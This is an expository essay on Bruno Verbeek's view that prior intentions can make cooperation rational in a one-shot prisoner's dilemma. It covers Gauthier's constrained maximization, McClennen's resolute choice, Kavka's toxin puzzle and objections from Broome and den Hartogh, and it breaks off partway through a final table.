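# Bruno Verbeek's argument that intentions can make cooperation rational in the prisoner's dilemma

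## The prisoner's dilemma and the theories of commitment before Verbeek

Bruno Verbeek teaches moral and political philosophy at Leiden University, and much of his work concerns social norms and rational commitment. In *Instrumental Rationality and Moral Philosophy* (2002), he set out to show that an intention formed earlier can give a rational agent a reason to cooperate, and so to comply with a norm even when she would gain by breaking it.

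The standard model of that situation is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. Their payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers stand for how much each player values an outcome, all things considered. This includes any concern she has for the other player, so the numbers need not measure selfish gain.

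If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by one point whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that it dominates cooperation. Yet two players who both defect get 1 point each, when they could have got 2 each by both cooperating.

Both players can see that mutual cooperation is the sensible thing to agree on, but talking beforehand does not help, because each still does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. *Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) spells out what the game excludes. Neither player can force the other to cooperate, or bind themselves in advance as Odysseus did when he had his sailors tie him to the mast. Nor can they set up fines or rewards that would change the order of the payoffs.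 Because they play only once, they also cannot punish a defector in a later round. If cooperation is rational in this game, it must be for some other reason.

### A disposition that pays

Thomas Hobbes raised the same problem through a character he called the Fool, who grants that it is rational to make agreements but asks why it would be rational to keep them when he would gain more by breaking them. Hobbes's solution was a sovereign strong enough to punish people who break agreements. According to Uzan-Milofsky's *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (2006), Gauthier wanted to give the Fool a moral answer instead of a political one, namely that people who reason well can constrain themselves to keep their agreements.

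Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) moves the question from actions to the kind of agent it is best to be. A straightforward maximizer does whatever promises the highest payoff in the case at hand, and keeps an agreement only when keeping it does that. A constrained maximizer cooperates with those she expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. More exactly, she looks at how likely the other player is to cooperate, and she cooperates if that leaves her better off than mutual defection would. (Gauthier adds that the joint outcome must be close to a fair bargain, a condition that mutual cooperation plainly meets in a symmetrical game like this one.)

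The constrained maximizer compares the expected payoff of cooperating with the payoff of mutual defection, which is 1. Let s be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating then brings 2s on average, which is more than 1 when s is above one half. Defecting brings 3s + (1 − s), or 1 + 2s, which is always exactly one point more than cooperating. The constrained maximizer knowingly gives up that extra point, and she does not do so to build a reputation. In a repeated game, even a straightforward maximizer may cooperate for the sake of later rounds, but only a constrained maximizer will still cooperate in a round that both players know to be the last.

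Gauthier argues that agents who care about payoffs have reason to be constrained maximizers. He first assumes that everyone's disposition is transparent. Nobody then cooperates with a straightforward maximizer, so she gets 1 every time. A constrained maximizer gets 2 when she meets another constrained maximizer and 1 otherwise. If a share r of the population consists of constrained maximizers, her average payoff is 1 + r, which is above 1 whenever there are others like her.

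Derek Parfit objected that real people cannot read one another so well, and Gauthier replaced transparency with what he called translucency: others can judge a person's disposition with better than chance accuracy, but not with certainty. Now the constrained maximizer runs a risk. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate, and q the probability that a constrained maximizer fails to spot a straightforward one, who does spot her and exploits her. Gauthier scales the payoffs so that exploiting the other brings 1, mutual cooperation u″, mutual defection u′, and being the victim 0. Everyone can count on u′ as a baseline, and the average payoffs are then:

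Constrained maximizer: u′ + rp(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)qu′

Straightforward maximizer: u′ + rq(1 − u′)

The constrained maximizer gains from successful meetings with her own kind and loses her baseline when someone fools her. The straightforward maximizer gains only from fooling others. Setting the first average above the second and rearranging gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)u′/[r(u″ − u′)]

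With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, u″ is two thirds and u′ is one third, so the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximizers, successful recognition must be more than three times as likely as exploitation. In that population, the two dispositions tie at 1.2 points each on the original scale when p is 0.6 and q is 0.2. If p rises to 0.8, the constrained maximizer gets 1.3 and the other disposition still gets 1.2. If only one person in ten is a constrained maximizer, the ratio of p to q must exceed 11. The required ratio stays above 2 even when almost everyone is a constrained maximizer, because a successful exploiter gains two points over mutual defection and a successful cooperator gains only one.

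So the result holds only under demanding conditions. Uzan-Milofsky complains that Gauthier says much about how the skill of spotting dispositions supports his argument but little about whether people have it or how they would acquire it. She also doubts that one can always treat cooperators and cheats differently. An athlete who suspects one rival of taking steroids cannot dope against that rival alone, because her choice also affects the honest runners in the race.

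The formula also omits the case in which one constrained maximizer recognises another and cooperates, but the other fails to recognise the first and defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds this accidental exploitation to the model but argues that the repaired version is still inadequate. On his reading, it fits a single rational actor who enters a population of simple rule-followers, but not the case Gauthier needed, in which everyone is choosing a disposition at the same time.

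Mintoff finds a problem that remains even when everyone is transparent. Suppose that I will cooperate if and only if I expect you to, that you will cooperate if and only if you expect me to, and that we both know this. It does not follow that either of us will expect anything, since each may be waiting for the other. Defining a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with other constrained maximizers is circular, because it gives no independent way of telling who they are. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for some further property to recognise, such as a readiness to return cooperation when moving second in a version of the game where the players take turns.

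If all of this can be fixed, Gauthier has shown that a cooperative disposition is advantageous, but he must still show that the cooperative act is rational. He argues that a fully rational person can reflect on her standard of deliberation and change it, and that acts which follow the better standard are rational because the standard is. A critic can accept every number above and still reject this step. The critic could reply that the disposition was worth having because of what it led other people to do, but that once they have done it, or failed to, defecting is worth one point more.

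### Plans that resist reconsideration

Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that intentions are useful because people with limited time and limited powers of calculation need to settle some questions about the future in advance. Bratman developed this account of commitment without any particular interest in solving the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose someone decides in March to attend a conference in Lisbon in June. Her plan is partial, because she has not yet thought about flights or hotels. It is also hierarchical, because she can change the airline without reconsidering the trip. Having decided to go, she has to work out how to get there and where to stay. The decision also rules out options that conflict with it, so she can reject an invitation to teach elsewhere that week without weighing its merits. Her plans have to be consistent, meaning that she could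 carry them all out together if her beliefs are true. They also have to be means-end coherent, so she is planning badly if she never settles how she will travel. Finally, the plan is fairly stable. She does not reconsider it every morning, though news of a cancelled keynote might lead her to do so.

The stability of intentions interests anyone who hopes to make cooperation rational, because it lets a past decision matter to a present one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives an example from the philosopher John Broome in which stability clearly helps. God has told Abraham to sacrifice Isaac. Neither obeying nor saving his son is better than the other, but they are not equally good either. Abraham may reasonably set out for the mountain and, it seems, just as reasonably turn back at its foot. But setting out and turning back is worse than never leaving, because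 setting out has already damaged the trust between father and son. If Abraham stuck to whichever decision he had made, he would avoid the one course that is definitely worse than another he could have taken.

At the foot of the mountain, though, neither of Abraham's remaining options is better than the other, so he gives up no identifiable advantage by sticking to his plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who sticks to her plan to cooperate gives up exactly one point. Bratman's plans are revisable, and it is far from clear that the kind of stability he describes should hold when abandoning the plan has a plain advantage.

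In *Rational Planning Agency*, Bratman (2017) grants that there are pragmatic reasons for being a planning agent but holds that they do not fully explain why the norms of planning have force in a particular case. He completes the explanation with self-governance, arguing that the norms track conditions under which a planning agent governs her own life, both at a time and over time. For plans over time, this leads to a modest conservatism. Gauthier leaves a similar problem open, since in both theories a general way of thinking is beneficial, but one can still ask why an agent should follow it on an occasion when it is not.

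### Three ways through a decision tree

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) deals with that occasion directly. Verbeek gives a short version of its central example in his 2007 paper *Justifying Rational Choice*. An agent can take B now, or pass it up and later choose between A and C. Among all three outcomes, she ranks A first, B second and C last. But her preferences are unstable, because she prefers C when only A and C remain. For example, a man might most like to go to a party and have one drink (A), and would rather stay at home (B) than drink all night (C), but he knows that once he is at the party he will want to drink all night.

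McClennen states three requirements that a rational plan seems to need to meet. Dynamic consistency requires that a plan acceptable at the start remain acceptable as the agent carries it out, so long as she learns nothing new. Normal and extensive form coincidence requires that she plan for the same outcome whether she chooses among A, B and C all at once or through a series of choices. Separability requires that, at each later point, the rest of the plan be acceptable if and only if it would be acceptable as a new plan starting there.

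An agent with stable preferences can easily satisfy all three conditions, but the agent in the decision tree can't. McClennen distinguishes ways of choosing by which condition each one violates.

| Chooser | What she does | Outcome | Requirement she violates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Passes up B, planning on A, then switches to C | C, her worst | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Foresees the switch and takes B at once | B, her second best | Normal and extensive form coincidence |
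| Resolute | Passes up B, planning on A, and then takes A | A, her best | Separability |

Hardly anyone defends the myopic chooser, but many decision theorists defend the sophisticated one. They reason that A was never available, because an agent cannot perform a plan that she will have reason to abandon halfway. Verbeek's exposition shows that this reasoning assumes separability. The agent has reason to abandon the plan at the second step only if she must compare A and C as though she had never decided anything, and without that requirement A is available again.

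McClennen argues for dropping it because the resolute chooser does better by her own standards. In *The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of his book, he recalls the embarrassing fact that a sophisticated agent will sometimes pay somebody a modest fee to act for her, although she would do better, however events turned out, by acting for herself and keeping the fee. He also sets out the obvious objection that people can make resolutions but cannot carry them out, because at the later point they will always choose as if starting afresh. If the critics are right, a would-be resolute chooser ends up with C, as the myopic chooser does, and the sophisticated chooser was right to settle for B.

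Part of this dispute is psychological, and there the critics claim too much, since people do sometimes have one drink and go home. The rest concerns what it would be rational to do at the second step, which the better outcome does not obviously settle. McClennen and Gauthier both infer that a way of choosing is rational because it leads to better outcomes. Verbeek later rejected this inference.

The tree also differs from the prisoner's dilemma in that the man at the party changes his preferences, whereas a player in the dilemma ranks exploiting the other (3) above mutual cooperation (2) throughout. The plan to cooperate is her best plan because the other player may respond to it, so resoluteness helps her only if he can tell what she plans. If he can, and he cooperates only with someone he expects to cooperate, a plan to exploit him will bring her 1 and a plan to cooperate will bring her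 2.

### An intention that pays when the act does not

Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, reduces this structure to a single agent. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention. You do not have to drink the toxin to be paid. The money will have been paid or withheld by the afternoon, and you are free to change your mind.

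The money is harder to win than it first looks. You would happily accept a day's illness for a million dollars, and the contract doesn't even require you to drink the toxin. But if you are planning tonight to change your mind tomorrow, you do not intend to drink it. The contract also forbids you to create a separate reason to drink, such as by hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't, or to have a hypnotist plant the intention. All you can do as midnight approaches is tell yourself that you will drink it.

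Philosophers call the million dollars an autonomous effect of the intention because it comes from having the intention rather than from carrying it out. Kavka thinks such effects are the wrong basis for an intention. He sees an intention as a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act, and you have no reason to drink the toxin and a good reason not to. We cannot intend whatever it would be useful to intend, any more than we can believe whatever it would be useful to believe. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* reports wide, though not universal, agreement that an ordinary rational agent could not form the intention just by deciding to.

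An intention to cooperate can work like the intention to drink the toxin in Kavka's puzzle. Suppose one player intends to cooperate, and the other detects her intention and responds by cooperating. The autonomous effect of her intention is then worth one point to her, the difference between mutual cooperation (2) and mutual defection (1). But when she comes to act, his choice no longer depends on hers, and defecting would bring her 3. If Kavka is right, foreseeing this prevents her from forming the intention, so the other player has nothing to detect. This threatens Gauthier's argument at an earlier point than the objections about recognition do, because it casts doubt on whether a rational agent could acquire the profitable disposition.

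Gauthier and McClennen took up the toxin puzzle. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticises their replies, which depend on how rationally forming an intention is connected with rationally acting on it. For a resolute chooser, intending to drink and then not drinking is not a plan that anyone can adopt, so the choice is between a million dollars with a day of illness and neither of the two. She should therefore form the intention and drink the toxin the next afternoon, even though the money is already in the bank. An agent who knows she would pour the toxin away at that point does not get the million, though many readers find it absurd to drink it.

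## The 2002 book: from norms to the intention to cooperate

Verbeek approaches the problem through everyday norms, such as keeping promises and returning help, and turns to plans and intentions only in the last two of the book's eight chapters. He starts from three earlier books, by David Lewis, Govert den Hartogh and Robert Sugden, that treat norms as conventions. Lewis and den Hartogh take seriously the picture of a rational person deliberating about what to do. Sugden finds that picture unrealistic and unnecessary, and explains norms by social evolution.

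### What conventions can explain

A convention gives people a reason to do something because they expect others to do it too. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet in the museum restaurant if they lose each other. The reception desk would have worked just as well, but each now expects the other to go to the restaurant, so each has a reason to go there. Nobody needs a moral motive to follow this kind of convention, since anyone who departs from it while others follow it does worse.

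Returning help is harder to explain, because the person who returns it gives something up. If people meet repeatedly, though, self-interest can still explain much of it. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the other player's cooperation always raises a player's payoff by 2 (call this b), and her own cooperation always lowers it by 1 (call this c). Suppose that after each round there is a chance p of another. The best-known strategy for such games is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It does badly when players make mistakes. In Robert Axelrod's computer tournament, tit-for-tat played against a strategy called JOSS, which was the same except that it defected without cause about a tenth of the time, and the two ended up defecting against each other continuously.

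Sugden's strategies let an offender make amends. A player who has defected without cause cooperates for the next n rounds while the other withholds cooperation, and then both cooperate again. The offender loses c in each of those n rounds and afterwards regains b − c per round, so making amends is worthwhile when pⁿ > c/b, where p is the chance of another round. Here c/b is one half, so one round of amends requires p to be above 0.5, and three rounds require it to be above about 0.8. If n is too large, the offender does better to stop cooperating for good.

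Verbeek discusses Sugden's proof at length, but he thinks a norm is more than a stable pattern of behaviour. People who live by a norm expect one another to comply, and they think it fitting to resent someone who doesn't.

The calculation also fails in some situations where norms still apply. If both players know that a round is the last, p is zero and there is no future cooperation to protect. If defectors can't be identified, others can't withhold cooperation from them. In a large group, people who stop cooperating because of one offender also hurt everyone who kept to the norm. Verbeek concludes that the conventionalist theory needs moral motives as well. He calls the reasons for complying in such situations cooperative virtues, and looks for them mainly in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

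### Motives that respond to other people

Altruism is the obvious candidate. Verbeek distinguishes the sympathetic altruist, who shares others' pleasure and pain, from the sacrificing altruist, who gives up her own interests without sharing their feelings. Suppose the payoffs measure only what each player gets for herself, and an altruist adds r times the other player's payoff to her own. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 2 + 2r to her and defecting is worth 3. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1 + r. In both cases she cooperates if r is above one half, so no value of r makes her cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

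Verbeek objects that the sympathetic altruist's decision therefore has nothing to do with the norm. If she has promised to help a neighbour, she would have helped him without the promise, and she would help him even if she were sure that he would let her down. Sympathetic altruists also do not face a prisoner's dilemma, because their concern for each other has changed what they prefer. A cooperative virtue, as Verbeek understands it, changes how a person responds to her preferences and need not change the preferences themselves.

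Jon Elster describes another unconditional cooperator, the everyday Kantian, who does whatever would be best if everyone did it. She compares the 2 points from universal cooperation with the 1 point from universal defection and cooperates, even if she knows that the other player will defect and leave her with 0. Her principle can also fail to coordinate people. If the friends in the museum had made no agreement, meeting at the restaurant would be as good as meeting at the reception desk, so they could not use the principle to decide where to go. Den Hartogh argues that well-informed everyday Kantians could still produce enough of a collective good such as a clean environment. Verbeek agrees, but replies that nothing in their principle requires them to be well informed about what others will do. He also denies that the principle is Kant's, since Kant was not asking which universal practice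 would have the best results.

In the book's fourth chapter, *Motives for Conditional Cooperation*, Verbeek (2002) allows that some people may cooperate unconditionally, but he thinks their motives cannot explain why rational agents comply with a norm because it is the norm. He turns instead to trust and fairness, which depend on what a person expects of others. Someone who trusts expects other people to behave in a certain way, and is ready to feel gratitude if they do and resentment if they don't. A trustworthy person does her part when others have relied on her, and a fair person does not enjoy the benefits of cooperation while leaving the burdens to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player with these motives chooses as a constrained maximizer would. However, Gauthier recommends that disposition because it benefits the person who has it, whereas Verbeek is looking for motives that could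 explain why people comply with norms.

In the next chapter, *Virtuous Motives*, Verbeek (2002) says he has so far shown only that these motives are cooperative dispositions. Whether they are also virtues depends on what a virtue is. Aristotle contrasts the temperate person, who has no bad appetites, with the self-controlled person, who has them and resists. A trustworthy player who still prefers exploiting the other player to cooperating looks more like the self-controlled person, and so falls short of full virtue by Aristotle's standard. Hume's standard is easier to meet, because for him a virtue is a quality that people approve of from an impartial point of view. Trustworthiness is then what Hume called an artificial virtue. People approve of it because trustworthy acts in general sustain a beneficial practice, even if a particular act does no good.

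### Signals of trustworthiness

Verbeek offers an indirect justification of these dispositions before the direct one, based on the economist Robert Frank's argument that trustworthy people could do well in evolution if others could recognise them, even imperfectly. Frank represents all the clues a person gives about her character by a single number, S, which averages 3 among trustworthy people and 2 among untrustworthy people. The values in each group follow a bell curve, which Frank cuts off two standard deviations from the mean, and the two curves partly overlap. S would always reveal whether a person was trustworthy if the curves did not overlap, and would be useless if they coincided.

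With the payoffs used so far, a trustworthy player, like a constrained maximizer, should cooperate only if the other player is more likely than not to cooperate. How likely that is depends on his signal and on the share h of trustworthy people in the population. If T(S) and U(S) are the heights of the trustworthy and untrustworthy curves at his signal, her condition is:

h/(1 − h) × T(S)/U(S) > c/(b − c)

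With b = 2 and c = 1, the right-hand side is 1. Suppose the standard deviation is one half. When half the population is trustworthy, she cooperates with anyone whose signal is above 2.5. When four in five are trustworthy, her threshold falls to about 2.15, and more than a third of the cheats pass it. When one in ten is trustworthy, her threshold rises to 3, and no cheat can produce a signal above that.

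Trustworthy people and cheats can therefore coexist. Trustworthy people are careful when cheats are common, and gain by cooperating with one another, but they are less careful when cheats are rare, which lets cheats do well. This mixture depends on the shapes of the curves and on the payoffs. Frank made it more robust by assuming that inspecting the signal reduces a person's payoff.

Joseph Harrington, another economist, showed that Frank's argument depends heavily on the assumption that the curves overlap only partly. If cheats can give every signal that trustworthy people can give, it no longer follows that trustworthy people do better. He also pointed out that it works only in a fairly small population. If trustworthy people are vanishingly rare in an infinite population, a stranger is almost certainly a cheat, whatever signal he gives.

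Verbeek replies that the farming communities he has in mind, where neighbours promise one another help, are small enough. An example that keeps the standard deviation at one half, but does not cut off the curves, shows why size matters. In a village of twenty with only two trustworthy people, each should cooperate with someone whose signal is above about 3.2, and roughly one trustworthy person in three gives a signal that strong. In a city of a million, also with only two, the signal would have to be almost 6, which practically nobody gives. The reply is good enough to explain how trustworthiness could get started, which is all it has to do. Once a fair share of people are trustworthy, population size hardly affects the condition.

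Later evolutionary work also gives commitment a central place. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, recommend studying games in which the players move one after the other, such as the trust game, instead of the prisoner's dilemma. Commitment can evolve in these games without repeated meetings or any special population structure. Akdeniz and van Veelen call the resulting behaviour "rationally irrational".

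This explains why a person who has received help may be inclined to return it, but it does not show that returning it is rational. A way of thinking can benefit people without being correct. Verbeek's example is a citizen of Stalin's Russia, whose life may go better if she believes everything the Communist Party claims, whether or not it is true. Likewise, the evolutionary success of trustworthy people is not evidence that a trustworthy act is rational when the person would gain more by cheating.

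### Plans that look back

The direct justification must give a reason for the act itself. Verbeek concludes that instrumentally rational deliberation cannot be purely forward-looking, and one can reconstruct the steps to that conclusion from his 2007 and 2008 papers.

Forward-looking deliberation depends on separability, McClennen's requirement that an agent judge the rest of a plan as if it were a new plan. Verbeek describes someone for whom it makes little sense. She wants to minimise the greatest regret she might feel, where regret is the difference between what she gets and the most she could have got under the same circumstances. She can take lottery B now, or pass it up and choose between A and C later. Each lottery's payoff depends on which of three events happens, and she has no idea how likely they are.

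| Lottery | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 | Greatest regret, all three compared | Greatest regret, A and C compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $5 | $2 | $10 | 8 | 8 |
| B | $10 | $5 | $1 | 9 | – |
| C | $0 | $10 | $4 | 10 | 6 |

When she compares all three options, she prefers A. If she passes up B and then compares only A and C, she prefers C. But she could still regret not having taken B, so by her own standard she should keep B in the comparison even when she can no longer have it. Verbeek concludes that she should plan on A and stick to her plan.

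This gives one kind of agent a reason to look back, but a player in the prisoner's dilemma need not care about regret. For her, the plan itself must give her some reason to follow it. In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) argues that it can, using the example of a modern Ulysses who walks home from the office past a bar called the Sirens. Ulysses decides to go straight home, though he foresees that he will prefer the bar once his friends call out to him. Taking another route would commit him causally, by putting the bar out of reach. Verbeek thinks the decision alone can commit him rationally, so that he could still walk into the bar but would be making a mistake.

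Ulysses has a reason to decide early because he may misjudge the options under pressure at the door. His decision can protect him from that mistake only if he does not reopen it without new information. He already took his friends' invitation and his change of preference into account when he decided, so neither gives him a reason to reconsider.

### Paying for the painting

Verbeek (2008), in *Reasons and Intentions*, applies the idea of rational commitment to a promise between strangers. A buyer wants a painting that the owner will sell for $100, but he doesn't have the cash with him. The owner leaves tomorrow for a distant country, and the two will probably never meet again. The buyer promises to transfer the money tomorrow if he can have the painting today. If he breaks his promise, it will be too difficult and expensive for her to sue him. With the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the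 possible outcomes are:

| What happens | Buyer | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| She hands over the painting and he pays | 2 | 2 |
| She hands over the painting and he does not pay | 3 | 0 |
| She keeps the painting | 1 | 1 |

If a buyer who only looks forward has the painting tomorrow, he will not pay, because paying will bring him 2 and keeping the money 3. He can work this out today. According to the primacy of action, it is rational to intend something only if there are reasons to do it that do not depend on the intention. He will have no such reason to pay, so he cannot rationally intend to pay. A seller who understands this keeps the painting, and the buyer gets 1.

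Suppose the buyer intends to pay and the seller recognises his intention. She hands over the painting, he pays the next day, and he gets 2. His extra point is an autonomous effect of the intention, since the payment comes too late to affect her decision. Verbeek, following the philosopher Michael Robins, calls an intention with such effects a strategic intention.

If autonomous effects can count as reasons for an intention, the buyer has a good reason to form this one. To show that it is also rational for him to pay once he has the painting, the argument needs a further premise, that the reasons for an intention also determine whether it is rational to carry it out. Verbeek calls this the primacy of intention. The stability of plans helps support it, because the buyer learns nothing new tomorrow. He already knows today that he will have the painting by then and that nobody will be able to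 make him pay, so neither fact gives him a reason to reconsider.

The buyer's case is still harder than that of Ulysses, who has a reason to rely on his earlier decision because he may misjudge the options at the door of the bar. The buyer will judge correctly tomorrow that keeping the money is worth one point more, and by then he will already have had the benefit of his intention. One can therefore agree with Verbeek about Ulysses and still doubt that the buyer should pay.

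In the prisoner's dilemma itself, both players need strategic intentions, which brings back the circle that Mintoff found in Gauthier's theory. Verbeek notes a similar objection by the philosopher Holly Smith. The sale avoids the circle because the seller moves first and only has to judge whether the buyer intends to pay.

The primacy of intention would also give officials a reason to follow rules that do no good in a particular case. The Missionaries of Charity wanted to turn two burnt-out buildings in Manhattan into a homeless shelter, but the city refused a permit because their plans had no elevator. Their order's rule forbade them to use one. The nuns never appealed, but Verbeek asks how a judge should have ruled if they had. If each ruling makes the law a little more predictable, a judge who looks only at the consequences of this ruling can count that benefit in favour of applying the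 code. But citizens may instead rely on the law because judges have committed themselves in advance to applying it. Predictability is then an autonomous effect of that commitment, and the judge may not count it under the primacy of action.

Verbeek does not recommend such commitments in every case. He imagines an eleven-year-old, Mark, who finds girls disgusting but expects that he will soon seek their company. Mark should not commit himself to avoiding them, because he has no reason to distrust his later judgment, and what is good for him will have changed. Someone who expects to lack the willpower to carry out a decision should take causal measures instead. A commitment can also lapse when there is new information. If the buyer discovers overnight that the painting is a forgery, he has a reason to reconsider paying, but he has none if he merely notices that the seller's plane has left.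 Verbeek also grants that reputation, convention or evolved cooperative traits might explain why people keep promises, without appealing to rational commitment.

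## Objections to reasons made by intending, and Verbeek's later answers

Verbeek's argument rests on two claims. A player can have a good reason to form an intention even if she has no independent reason for the act, and once she has formed the intention, she has a reason to carry it out. Philosophers have attacked both claims. Most were writing about Gauthier, Bratman or McClennen, and several wrote before Verbeek's book appeared in 2002, so their objections are to this kind of argument and not to his book in particular.

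### A reason to intend but none to act

According to the primacy of action, a player who will have no reason to cooperate later has no reason to intend to cooperate now, no matter how much she would gain from having the intention. Verbeek connects this view with Donald Davidson's theory that an intention consists of suitable desires and beliefs about the act. For example, someone intends to drink a glass of water because she wants to quench her thirst and believes that water will do it. If an intention consists only of such desires and beliefs, then only reasons for the act can be reasons for the intention, and the benefits of merely having the intention are irrelevant.

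In 2007, Verbeek answered with the case of Ulysses and the bar. An opponent can ask why Ulysses relies on his present preference when he will carry out the decision later. Verbeek points again to the risk of a mistake at the door, which is a reason to decide early but not one of the merits of going home. Breaking a complicated problem into manageable parts and coordinating with others are also reasons to decide in advance.

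Verbeek defends what he calls the primacy of planning, the view that the reasons for the intended act are not the only things that determine whether a plan is rational. This is weaker than the primacy of intention, which he defined in 2008 as the view that all and only the reasons for the intention determine whether the act is rational. Somebody could accept the primacy of planning, agree that the buyer of the painting has a reason to intend to pay, and still think that the extra point he would get by keeping the money counts against paying. Under the primacy of intention, that extra point doesn't count. Showing that cooperation is rational in the prisoner's dilemma requires something close to the stronger view, since the independent reasons for acting always favour defection.

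It would be easier to explain how a decision leads to the act if deciding removed the alternative. Elster equates what a person prefers with what she chooses, so in his view nobody can simply choose against a current preference. Ulysses can commit himself only by putting a causal barrier in his own way. Scott Shapiro, a legal philosopher, treats the decision itself as such a barrier. In his view, if Ulysses has really decided to go home, he can no longer enter the bar, and going home is rational because he has no other option.

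Verbeek objects that this explains why Ulysses cannot enter the bar, when the question was why he should not. It would also make decisions a perfect cure for weakness of will. If Ulysses ended up drinking with his friends, Shapiro would have to conclude that he had never made a genuine decision.

Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, rejects a similar proposal by the philosopher Howard Sobel. Sobel imagines a person who wants to be sure of not answering the door. She could handcuff herself to the stove or do "that sort of thing" in her head. Mintoff replies that being unable to do otherwise is not an intention, and that a woman in handcuffs could not free herself if she discovered a mistake. A firm decision that she could still revoke would reassure other people just as well, at less risk. Mintoff admits that an irrevocable decision would be more useful in the toxin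 puzzle, but its usefulness is not evidence that rational people can make one.

### Creating a reason by deciding

Ulysses's decision changes neither the bar nor his home, so critics ask how it can give him a new reason to go home. Someone who buys a non-refundable ticket to a conference has changed her situation, since she will waste the money if she stays away, but someone who has only decided to go has nothing to lose yet. Critics call it bootstrapping when a reason appears at the moment of decision, and Sobel compares it to magic. Verbeek accepts that he faces a dilemma in which either decisions can create reasons or they cannot justify what people later do. John Broome and Govert den Hartogh both thought they could avoid this dilemma.

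Broome distinguishes reasons from requirements. Sunny weather is a reason to go to the beach, and it remains a reason even when a deadline outweighs it. A requirement has no weight, and a person either meets it or doesn't. Suppose someone aims to rule the world and can do so only by killing 5,000 people. He has no reason to kill them, but rationality requires him either to kill them or to give up the aim. In the same way, Ulysses's decision gives him no reason to go home, but rationality requires him either to go home or to revoke the decision.

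The buyer can meet this requirement without paying. Once he has the painting, he can drop his intention to pay and keep the money, without ever intending one thing while doing another. Verbeek's first criticism of Broome is that the requirement doesn't explain why a plan should resist reconsideration.

Den Hartogh compares an earlier decision to the instructions of an authority. A traffic warden gives drivers a reason to keep right by making each of them expect the others to do so. A doctor gives a patient a reason to take antibiotics because the doctor is better placed to judge what the patient needs. Den Hartogh thinks that earlier decisions have only the doctor's kind of authority, which he calls epistemic. Ulysses should defer to his earlier self as long as that self was the better judge, and he may reconsider when he has grounds to doubt that. His decision gives a definite form to his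 existing reason to avoid a last-minute mistake, rather than creating a wholly new reason.

Verbeek's counterexample to both proposals comes from the economist Peter Diamond. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She does not mind which child gets it, but she thinks tossing a coin is fairer than picking one. She decides on heads for Peter and tails for Jane, and the coin lands tails. Fairness now gives her a strong reason to give the treat to Jane. If she had assigned the sides the other way, the same toss would have given her a reason to give it to Peter. She has no doubts about her judgment, so her decision must have had more than epistemic authority.

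Broome replied in conversation that the treat should go to Jane because Peter would have got it if the coin had landed heads, and this is a fact about the world. Verbeek answers that it is a fact only because of what the mother decided. He seems right about that, but the example doesn't prove enough for his argument. The mother already had a reason to be fair, and her decision settled what fairness would require after the toss. She also loses nothing by giving Jane the treat, because she was indifferent between the children, whereas the buyer loses a point by paying. If the buyer cares about being fair to the seller, his payoffs already include that concern, and if it is strong enough to make him pay, he does not face a prisoner's dilemma.

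Verbeek concludes that people sometimes do create reasons by deciding, so bootstrapping cannot be objectionable in itself. He concedes that Ulysses may not be an example. Ulysses's reasons for ignoring his later preference may all come from his being a worse judge at the bar, and Verbeek tends to agree with den Hartogh about this. He doubts only that the same account fits every commitment.

Given this concession, the case of Ulysses does not support cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The buyer has no reason to distrust his later judgment, so his earlier self cannot advise him as a doctor would. Den Hartogh draws the same conclusion in general terms and denies that autonomous effects bear on whether a decision is rational.

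Mintoff uses a similar case to argue for the opposite conclusion. A man offers you thirty dollars now if you will mow his lawn for the ten weeks he is away. You take the money and form the intention to mow. Before you agreed, you had evidence that mowing would be more trouble than it was worth to you, and the intention adds nothing to that evidence. If you still have a reason to mow, the intention must supply it in some way other than by adding evidence.

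Mintoff considers four explanations: intentions might just be desires, they might remove the alternatives, they might change preferences indirectly (for example, by serving as evidence), or they might be reasons in their own right. He rejects the first three, and in the 2008 volume he sketches a theory of practical reasoning to support the fourth. Because he argues by elimination, he has to assume that you have a reason to mow. A critic who follows Kavka can deny that a rational person with no other motive for mowing could sincerely make the agreement. Ordinary people who make such agreements usually have other motives, such as a dislike of cheating.

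### Looking back at the end

Bratman wanted to explain why it is rational to resist temptation without also recommending drinking the toxin. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), he proposed a no-regret test. An agent asks whether, at the end of her plan, she would be glad to have kept to it and whether she would regret having abandoned it. Verbeek illustrates temptation with a man who has inherited a cellar of fine Shiraz. His doctor warns him that he will die within a year if he keeps drinking. One more bottle would do almost no harm, but he could say the same every evening. If he gives up drinking, he will later be glad that he did.

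The test gives a different answer once the agent has already received the benefit.

| | Keeps the commitment | Abandons it at the last moment | Never makes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ulysses** | Dinner and a good night's sleep | An evening he will probably regret | The same evening |
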